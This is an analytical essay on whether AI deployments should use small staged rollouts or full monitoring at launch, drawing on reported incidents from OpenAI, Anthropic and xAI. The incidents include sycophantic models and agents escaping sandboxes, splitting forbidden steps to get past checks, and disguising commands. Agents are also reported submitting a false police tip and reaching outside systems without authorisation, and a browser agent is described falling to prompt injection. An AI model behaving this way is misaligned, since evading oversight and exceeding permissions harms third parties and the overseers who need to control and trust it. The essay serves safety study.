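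Delaying the rollout can cost more than all the monitoring. If the assistant saves the retailer 50 cents a session, it saves $100,000 a day at full exposure, so postponing the whole rollout by a week costs $700,000. The grader, the second model and five hours of human review together cost about $810 a day, so the same money would fund them for more than two years. Twenty such graders would cost about $16,200 a day, and $700,000 would fund them for six weeks.

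Opening the assistant to only 1% of customers doesn't reduce this cost, because waiting for the monitors also delays the full release. The retailer avoids the cost only if the monitors are ready by the time the assistant is, for example because one group of engineers builds them while another tests the assistant with staff. The calculation also omits the harm that monitors prevent, and a company that fears a severe failure may accept a long wait. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, reported that OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks in 2026 and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards.

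## What went unnoticed in public launches?

The retailer can calculate what a monitor will cost, but not whether it will catch the failure that turns out to matter. Several AI companies have publicly explained how they missed such a failure. Their accounts point to three causes: a team may examine too few sessions, measure the wrong thing, or see a warning and go ahead anyway, and examining more sessions fixes only the first.

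An early case was Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023. Microsoft opened a preview to selected people in more than 169 countries, and after a week its post *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users' ratings of the answers were positive. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers hadn't intended. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how it made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft then capped sessions at five questions, and soon afterwards at six. Only about 1% of conversations had run to 50 or more messages, so they would barely have affected an average rating. The cap prevented failures in long sessions without a monitor having to detect them.

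### An update that users liked

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff watched early use for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The update was live for everyone for about three days, and for some users a day longer.

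OpenAI had already run automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour, checked it for safety problems, had experts talk to it, and given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. The results were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *The New York Times*, report that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily.

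A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the A/B test relied on much the same signal that had helped make the model sycophantic. None of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy.

Later experiments suggest this is a general weakness of approval ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, and trusted the model more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a test closer to OpenAI's. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it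 understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

Users don't always rate more flattering replies higher, however. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) preferred mild approval to criticism, but their ratings fell once the replies became openly sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant scored higher for satisfaction and trust than both the sycophantic versions and a strictly objective one. Gross flattery may therefore show up in ratings, while a milder form may go unnoticed or even raise them.

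Measuring flattery instead would have required monitoring very few sessions. If the update flattered users in one session in ten, a flattery grader with a recall of 0.8 would flag about eight sessions in a sample of 100, and OpenAI could have compared that count with the old version's. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Managers chose to launch on the favourable figures despite these impressions. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

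That promise could cause needless delays if testers often object to harmless changes. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers said an update felt wrong when it turned out to be fine. A less disruptive way to handle a vague doubt is to measure the suspected problem. Two reviewers could have compared 100 pairs of replies blind and counted the flattering ones before the launch decision.

A slower rollout would probably have limited the harm, though it might not have revealed the fault any sooner. The A/B test was already a small first stage, and the update passed it. If OpenAI had then paused at 5% of its weekly users, about 25 million people would have had the new version, probably enough for complaints to appear in public. If the fault had become clear just as quickly, the update would have reached a twentieth as many people.

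Rolling back didn't fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates that way. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress in conversations.

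Here too, the lack of a monitor mattered more than the number of sessions. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, a monitor with a recall of 0.8 would flag about one user in 1,800, so OpenAI could have found such cases in a modest sample if it had looked for them. The figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, since some would have had symptoms anyway.

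### Weeks of worse answers from Claude

In August 2025, three separate bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic, which serves its models to millions of people, published *A postmortem of three recent issues* that September, describing in unusual detail how it had failed to notice the bugs.

On 5 August, the first bug began sending 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they shared work among servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and finished releasing it on its own platforms on 16 September.

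The second bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. It affected two larger models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third arose when a change to how Claude picks its next token exposed a fault in other software that could drop the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic's postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of this change. Engineers reversed it for one model on 4 September and, after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault, for another on 12 September.

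Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety tests and tracking performance metrics, and it normally tried changes on a canary group first. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

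A single complaint like this is weak evidence. Willison remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that people often say a model has got worse when it hasn't. A team therefore needs to know its normal rate of complaints and keep a dated list of every change, so that it can see what changed just before a rise.

The routing bug was in effect an accidental canary release. It affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days before the server change spread it further, and nobody stopped it in that time. Another small stage would not have helped unless the team had compared the right groups.

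Suppose 90% of correctly routed replies pass a quality check, but only 80% of misrouted ones do. If 0.8% of replies are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.08 percentage points. To detect that fall reliably, a team would need to grade about 2.2 million replies before the change and as many after it. Comparing replies from the two types of server would require only about 200 from each. A simple rule that flags short requests sent to the servers for long texts could work even better.

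The small average also hid how many people the bug had affected. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described it on 9 September as affecting a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem added that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more severely, because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the server that had handled it before.

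Too little coverage was also part of the problem. Anthropic tested its systems regularly but did not run quality tests continuously on the systems serving users. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could open conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic has since promised continuous testing in production and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which needs little computation and could have been applied to every reply from the start.

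### New faults in Claude Code

These improvements did not prevent another decline in quality the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes to its coding agent and related products. Anthropic immediately confirmed that the underlying service was unaffected, but it doesn't say whether the monitoring it had promised in 2025 made this possible.

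On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long pauses could make the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the team considered that a good trade. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people didn't change it, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. The tests had shown the loss of quality but not how much users would mind it, which Anthropic could have learned by giving the new default to a small group and asking them.

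The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had access to its reasons for earlier decisions and began to repeat itself. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

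Monitoring more live sessions might have exposed this bug sooner if the team had looked at resumed sessions separately. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing saved work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Simply counting how often resumed sessions reused saved work might have revealed the bug, even if no grader had noticed Claude's forgetfulness.

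Nolan (2026) reported on the users' complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April. Two days later, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem, Anthropic released an instruction that told Claude to keep most final replies to 100 words or fewer. The instruction made Claude's coding worse. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A team that already has unexplained complaints should probably stop making changes that could affect quality, because each one adds another possible cause.

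Anthropic has promised to run broader tests on every change to these instructions and to have more employees use the same version as the public. It has also promised more gradual releases, with waits between stages, for changes that might reduce quality. Those waits would help with the reasoning default and perhaps with the memory bug, but only if someone compares the affected users with the others.

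### Sixteen hours of offensive posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people mention it on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok was using. One was not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Another was to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users.

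xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X that afternoon, 16 hours after the update. If staff noticed at 9 a.m., for example, Grok had been running with the old instructions for ten hours before they knew, and ran for another six before they stopped it. xAI gave no figure for how many offensive replies Grok posted or how many people read them. Its apology, which The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) reproduces, thanked X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem.

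Two months earlier, after Grok spread a conspiracy theory, xAI had promised a 24-hour monitoring team to deal with answers its automated systems missed, as Gizmodo reported at the time. xAI hasn't explained what that team was doing on the night of 7 July. The team may not have been fully in place, or it may have seen the posts but lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

Grok's praise for Hitler is the clearest case in which greater coverage would have helped, because a classifier can recognise such praise much more easily than a slight fall in code quality. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts. This suggests that its earlier monitoring either didn't block such posts or didn't do so well enough. An after-the-fact monitor could also have raised an alarm within minutes, but someone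 would have had to be available and authorised to act on it.

A slower rollout would have reduced the number of offensive replies, but the share of users who receive a faulty version is a poor guide to harm when its replies are public. Even if only 1% of users had received it, anyone on X could still have read and copied its posts. Stopping Grok didn't remove those copies. A week later, Willison (2025) noted xAI's explanation of another failure, in which people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, and it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes.

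The old instructions may also not have been the whole cause. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that by 6 July xAI had rewritten Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could support. xAI had therefore been deliberately moving Grok in a similar direction before the accident. A monitor can count offensive replies, but the company still has to decide how many to accept and which kinds to prevent.

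### What would have caught each fault?

The last three columns of this table are judgments based on the companies' accounts, since nobody has rerun these launches with different monitoring.

| Fault | Time live | Would examining more sessions have helped? | Would a different measure have helped? | Would a slower rollout have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 4 days | No | Yes, a test for sycophancy | It would have reduced the harm |
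| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 days to the first fix | Only with a better comparison | Yes, comparing types of server | No, it had already spent 24 days at 0.8% |
| Claude's stray characters | 3 to 8 days | Yes | Yes, a rule for unexpected characters | Yes, with that rule in place |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 34 days | No | Yes, asking users which default they preferred | Yes |
| Claude Code's lost memory | 15 days | Probably | Yes, tracking resumed sessions separately | Perhaps |
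| Claude Code's length limit | 4 days | Unclear | Yes, a broader set of tests | Perhaps |
| Grok's offensive posts | 16 hours | Yes, with a monitor that could block them | Not needed if the monitor recognised hate speech | It would have reduced the number of posts |

Measuring something different would have helped in most of these cases, often with only a small sample. Full monitoring at launch would still have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy because OpenAI had planned no test for it. The cases therefore support adding monitors as a team learns, but not examining fewer sessions. They also show that users can report problems late and unclearly, so a team that relies on users to find new problems must expect some harm before it finds them.

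Unexpected behavior is much easier to find once somebody knows what to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures without any test score falling. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them when investigating the complaints, and they found that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch.

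When the habit of mentioning goblins grew again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI split its figures by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest. Training had rewarded that personality for metaphors involving creatures, and the habit had spread to the others.

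### Failures that become public

These cases don't show how often either approach works. Companies rarely write publicly about launches that went well or faults caught in a canary release, and nobody can write a postmortem of an undiscovered failure. Anthropic said in its 2025 postmortem that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Journalists also have more reason to cover a conspicuous withdrawal than a quiet one. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a Google Earth feature that lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool that lasted a week, but we can't tell from such a list how many similar features stayed in use without trouble.

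The same selection makes users seem to find a larger share of problems than they do. A fault that staff find first may never become public, while one that thousands of users complain about almost certainly will. These cases therefore don't show that monitors seldom find anything.

OpenAI did report a total, though a small one: it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It withdrew one of them for sycophancy. But by Altman's description, at least two were too sycophantic, so counting withdrawals would understate the failures. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need records of every launch by many companies, including the uneventful ones, with the exposure and monitoring coverage at each stage and the harm people later found.

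## What have small, closely watched releases caught?

Companies rarely write about faults they catch early, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described several, mostly in agents that their own staff were using or testing.

### A model that kept trying

By May 2026, OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI allowed only limited internal use of the model and monitored what it did.

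This model often kept looking for a way around technical restrictions, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one test, it found a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on call for posting results on a public code-sharing site. After an hour, it found a weakness in its sandbox and used it to post the result on that site. In another case, it got past a check on individual actions by splitting a forbidden step into parts that each looked harmless.

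That July, OpenAI reported that its tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained this one to remember them. It then restored limited access after adding the monitor that follows a session's whole history and can pause the session.

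Keeping the release small did not contain all of its effects. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the training method, and the next six record-breaking entries to the benchmark cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing. Revealing a better training method harmed nobody, but if the post had contained a customer's data, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

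Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to reach some belonging to other employees. The test is a useful check on known failures, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of failure because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay.

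By July, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It didn't say how many sessions that covered. If there were 1,000 sessions and the monitor would have caught every serious evasion, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one evasion in 330 sessions. If the monitor would have caught only half of them, the limit would be about one in 167.

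Supporters of either approach could cite this case. OpenAI monitored the model from the start, and says that this and the limited access allowed it to identify the problems. But it also needed a monitor it hadn't planned, which it built only after real use showed what was missing. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It doesn't say whether a monitor, an employee or an outsider noticed each failure first, or how long that took, so we can't tell how much the original monitoring contributed.

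### Almost every coding session

OpenAI might have been able to plan for some of these failures. In March 2026, it had published *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, about a system that covered 99.9% of its coding agents' work inside the company. The monitor, a version of GPT-5.4, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

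The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past checks, using other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some wrote text that could manipulate the user. OpenAI found no sabotage and no sign of an agent secretly pursuing its own goal. It thought the agents were too eager to finish their assigned tasks.

So OpenAI already knew that its agents sometimes tried to get around restrictions and put files online. The long-running model did similar things, but it was more persistent and succeeded more often. OpenAI also already had a monitor that read whole sessions, but according to IT Brief UK, the March system read them only after they had ended. This delay is a bigger drawback when sessions are long. If an agent works for three days and does something harmful in the first hour, staff may not find out until almost three days later.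 The monitor OpenAI added by July reads the session while the agent is still working.

A team planning for longer sessions could have foreseen that problem without an incident. It would have been harder to predict which restrictions the model would get around and how, and OpenAI probably did need to watch the model work to find out.

The March system is the closest published example of full coverage. The 0.1% of work it missed may matter more than its size suggests, because it came mainly from custom or local setups, where agents may behave differently. If failures were 100 times as common in that work as elsewhere, it would contain about 9% of all failures. The retailer could have a similar gap if its assistant also answered customers through an old phone app that didn't send its records to the monitor.

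Using one of OpenAI's own models as the monitor is also risky, because it may share the agents' blind spots or, in the worst case, cooperate with them. The company therefore has several models, including older ones, check each session.

### A browser agent for 1,000 subscribers

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a Chrome extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to make the model do something its user didn't ask for.

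Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an email claiming that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Without the extension's new safeguards, Claude deleted them and didn't ask first. Anthropic tested 123 such cases, covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attacks, such as ones using form fields that people can't see, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

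The software developer Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was wise to release such agents without completely reliable protection. The tests used an autonomous mode that Anthropic didn't recommend. By default, Claude asked users before it bought or published anything or shared personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. The risk to a typical tester was therefore lower than 11.2% per attack, though Anthropic didn't say by how much.

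Anthropic widened access twice over the following year, and made its tests harder as the defences improved.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Test | Attacks that succeeded without added safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Automated attacker with 100 tries at each task, against Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
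| August 2026 | All paying subscribers | Stronger attacks from professional testers, against Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The attacker in the November test combined many known techniques and adapted to what it saw. The original safeguards reduced its success rate by only 5% to 22%, depending on the model. The improved safeguards reduced it by about 80% or more, but Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate was still a "meaningful risk".

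By August 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without the extra safeguards, so the company retired the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that in the harder test that replaced it, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards of November 2025. With roughly the same model and safeguards, the rate on the original test had been 1.4% when Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Anthropic had also changed how it graded the attacks, but the new method produces fewer false positives, which should have lowered the figure. The test used for the November release was therefore weaker than it looked. Testers had picked the new attacks for their strength, so the 16.7% doesn't mean that one in six real attacks on users worked.

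It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pilot itself. Anthropic trains its models and safeguards on a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It did not say in any of its three announcements how many of these attacks came from real use. Suppose each of the 1,000 subscribers gave Claude ten tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 involved a malicious page. Claude would face one attack a day, or about 90 before access widened in November. That would be enough to discover a few new tricks but far too few to show whether attacks succeeded 1% or 2% of the time. Criminals, like the retailer's fraudsters, also have little reason to target so few users. Anthropic therefore needed its own attackers to measure the risk, with or without a pilot.

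Anthropic added more kinds of monitoring as the number of users grew. In August 2025, it relied mostly on users' permission and was starting to build classifiers to spot suspicious instructions. By November, it was scanning all untrusted content that reached the model. When it opened the extension to every paying customer, it stopped requiring their approval for each action. By then it had added a blocking monitor, a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before the action runs. No attacks got past the full set of safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. On Claude Fable 5, 0.3% did, all in cases that Anthropic considered minor.

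### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's staff had less success monitoring their own tests. On 18 July 2026, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled it in, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

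The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police.

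Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases from tests and staff use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was meant to require payment or an access token, and got around limits on the web pages it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effect, and that in most of them Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its own model's behaviour.

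No customer was using Claude in the Philadelphia test, so its exposure was zero by the usual measure, but the test still reached a police department that had never agreed to take part. As with Grok's public posts, the number of users was a poor guide to the possible harm, because the agent could act on other people's systems. If the retailer's assistant can email couriers, for example, a mistake at 1% exposure may disrupt deliveries for customers who have never used it.

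A small release also does little good if nobody notices its failures. With an 81-day delay, the retailer's 5% release would harm about 81 customers, while a fully monitored launch to everyone with a one-day response would harm about 21.

An earlier case had taken even longer to discover. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Staff found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which they thought this could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found a fourth incident, from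 January, in these transcripts in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic could check its earlier conclusion because it had kept the records, but this check came seven months after the January incident. A monitor with high recall would not have caught that incident in July, because the missing transcripts were not in the set Anthropic searched then.

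In August, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, though, because that test was supposed to use live web pages and Claude only needed to fill in a form.

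After finding the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In effect, it adopted full monitoring at launch for this kind of test, even though the tests have no customers. Until access returns, staff can't see how Claude behaves on the live web in those tests.

### What outsiders can check

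These accounts come almost entirely from the companies themselves. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the research institute GovAI, examines what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about monitors that review their internal agents' work after the fact. It concludes that outsiders can't tell how effective this monitoring is. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about it, so the lack of similar accounts from competitors is no evidence of better behaviour.

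OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently reported. But employees may notice only the obvious cases. If agents misbehave in 100 sessions and employees report ten of them, a monitor that flags those ten and 20 of the other 90 catches every reported session but only 30% of the sessions with misbehavior.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are invented records of harmful things an agent might do. It doesn't report how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. Each filter can discard a real failure, as in the retailer's chain of checks, so the published figure may overstate how many attacks the company would act on.

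GovAI wants companies to publish the share of work they monitor for each type of use, how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer and are then escalated, and the time between an attack and its detection. Publishing that time would have made a delay like the one in Philadelphia easier to see. GovAI also asks companies to make the synthetic attacks realistic, because these figures mean little if the attacks are easier to spot than real ones.

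Publishing such figures could conceivably help an agent avoid its monitors. But a very capable agent might assume that the company monitors everything anyway, and it would learn little about how to avoid a flag from the share of sessions examined. Details of the gaps, such as which custom setups lack a monitor, would help it more, and a company could keep those private.

Some outsiders have seen more than the public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers thought the claim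 was probably right, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Companies choose which cases to publish, which is a reason to be cautious about every success described here. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, did not test the monitors, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

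METR has since gained much closer access. According to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), from 15 October six METR staff could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely. But to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers may have to take the conclusions on trust.

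## When must monitoring be complete before launch?

The failures that OpenAI and Anthropic found in their small releases mostly did little damage, so the companies could fix the cause and carry on. A team can learn this way only if it can survive the first failure and put it right. An employee can apologise for a badly worded reply from the retailer's assistant, and an engineer can change the assistant's instructions. But if the assistant deletes the order records and there is no backup, the team will learn of the problem too late to recover them.

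| What the assistant does | Can anyone undo it? | What must be ready for the first session |
|---|---|---|
| Words a reply badly | Yes, with an apology | A grader that reads a sample afterwards |
| Refunds $40 to the wrong person | Rarely, but the retailer can afford it | A check of every refund afterwards |
| Deletes order records | Only with a backup | A tested backup, and a check that can block the deletion |
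| Gives a customer's address to a violent former partner | No | A check that can block the reply |
| Helps a thief take over customers' accounts | Only in part | A check that can block the action, and a way to suspend the thief |

### What blocking changes

With an after-the-fact monitor, an average of 1 ÷ (s × r) failures do harm up to and including the first one it detects, where s is coverage and r is recall. A blocking monitor stops the failure it detects, so only the earlier ones do harm:

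harmful failures before the first detection = 1 ÷ (s × r) − 1

| Coverage and recall | Harmful failures, after-the-fact monitor | Harmful failures, blocking monitor | Chance that the first failure gets past the blocking monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0.8 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| 100% and 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 100% and 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1% |

A blocking monitor that checks only 5% of sessions is barely better than one that checks them the next day. At full coverage, raising recall from 0.8 to 0.99 hardly helps the next-day monitor but cuts the harm that gets past the blocking monitor by a factor of 25. For an irreversible failure, the team therefore needs a blocking monitor that checks every session and has to do most of the tuning before launch.

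A small release can delay a disaster but can't rule one out. Suppose the assistant destroys the order records once in ten million sessions. The chance that this happens during a two-week stage is 1.4% at 5% exposure and 24% at full exposure. But two weeks without a failure is very little evidence about a failure this rare. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 30 million sessions without a failure to show that the rate is below one in ten million, which would take more than eight years at 5% exposure.

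The retailer needs fewer monitors at launch if it makes more actions reversible. If it holds each refund until the next morning, a grader that runs overnight can still cancel a wrong one. If a "deleted" order is only hidden for 30 days, staff can restore it. An address can't be taken back once someone has read it, so the check on sharing addresses has to work from the first session. Until it does, the retailer can launch an assistant that has no access to addresses.

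### Thresholds at the laboratories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies the same reasoning to much larger harms. It covers abilities that could contribute to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its five criteria for tracking an ability is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The framework acknowledges in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them.

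The framework has two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat, must also have them during development. Neither threshold depends on how many users the model will have.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, laboratories' policies commonly commit them to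 halting development if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. They included its weapons classifiers and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models were dangerous enough to need these protections. It couldn't rule this out for Opus 4, so it switched them on as a precaution, without having established that they were needed.

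Anthropic then adjusted the classifiers while they were running. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it said it had halved their false positives since Opus 4, and it later tested the cheaper design that uses probes. This reverses the usual order of growing monitoring. It makes sense to start with strict checks and relax them as evidence comes in, because a wrongly blocked biology student can try another source, but nobody can retrieve weapon instructions from a terrorist.

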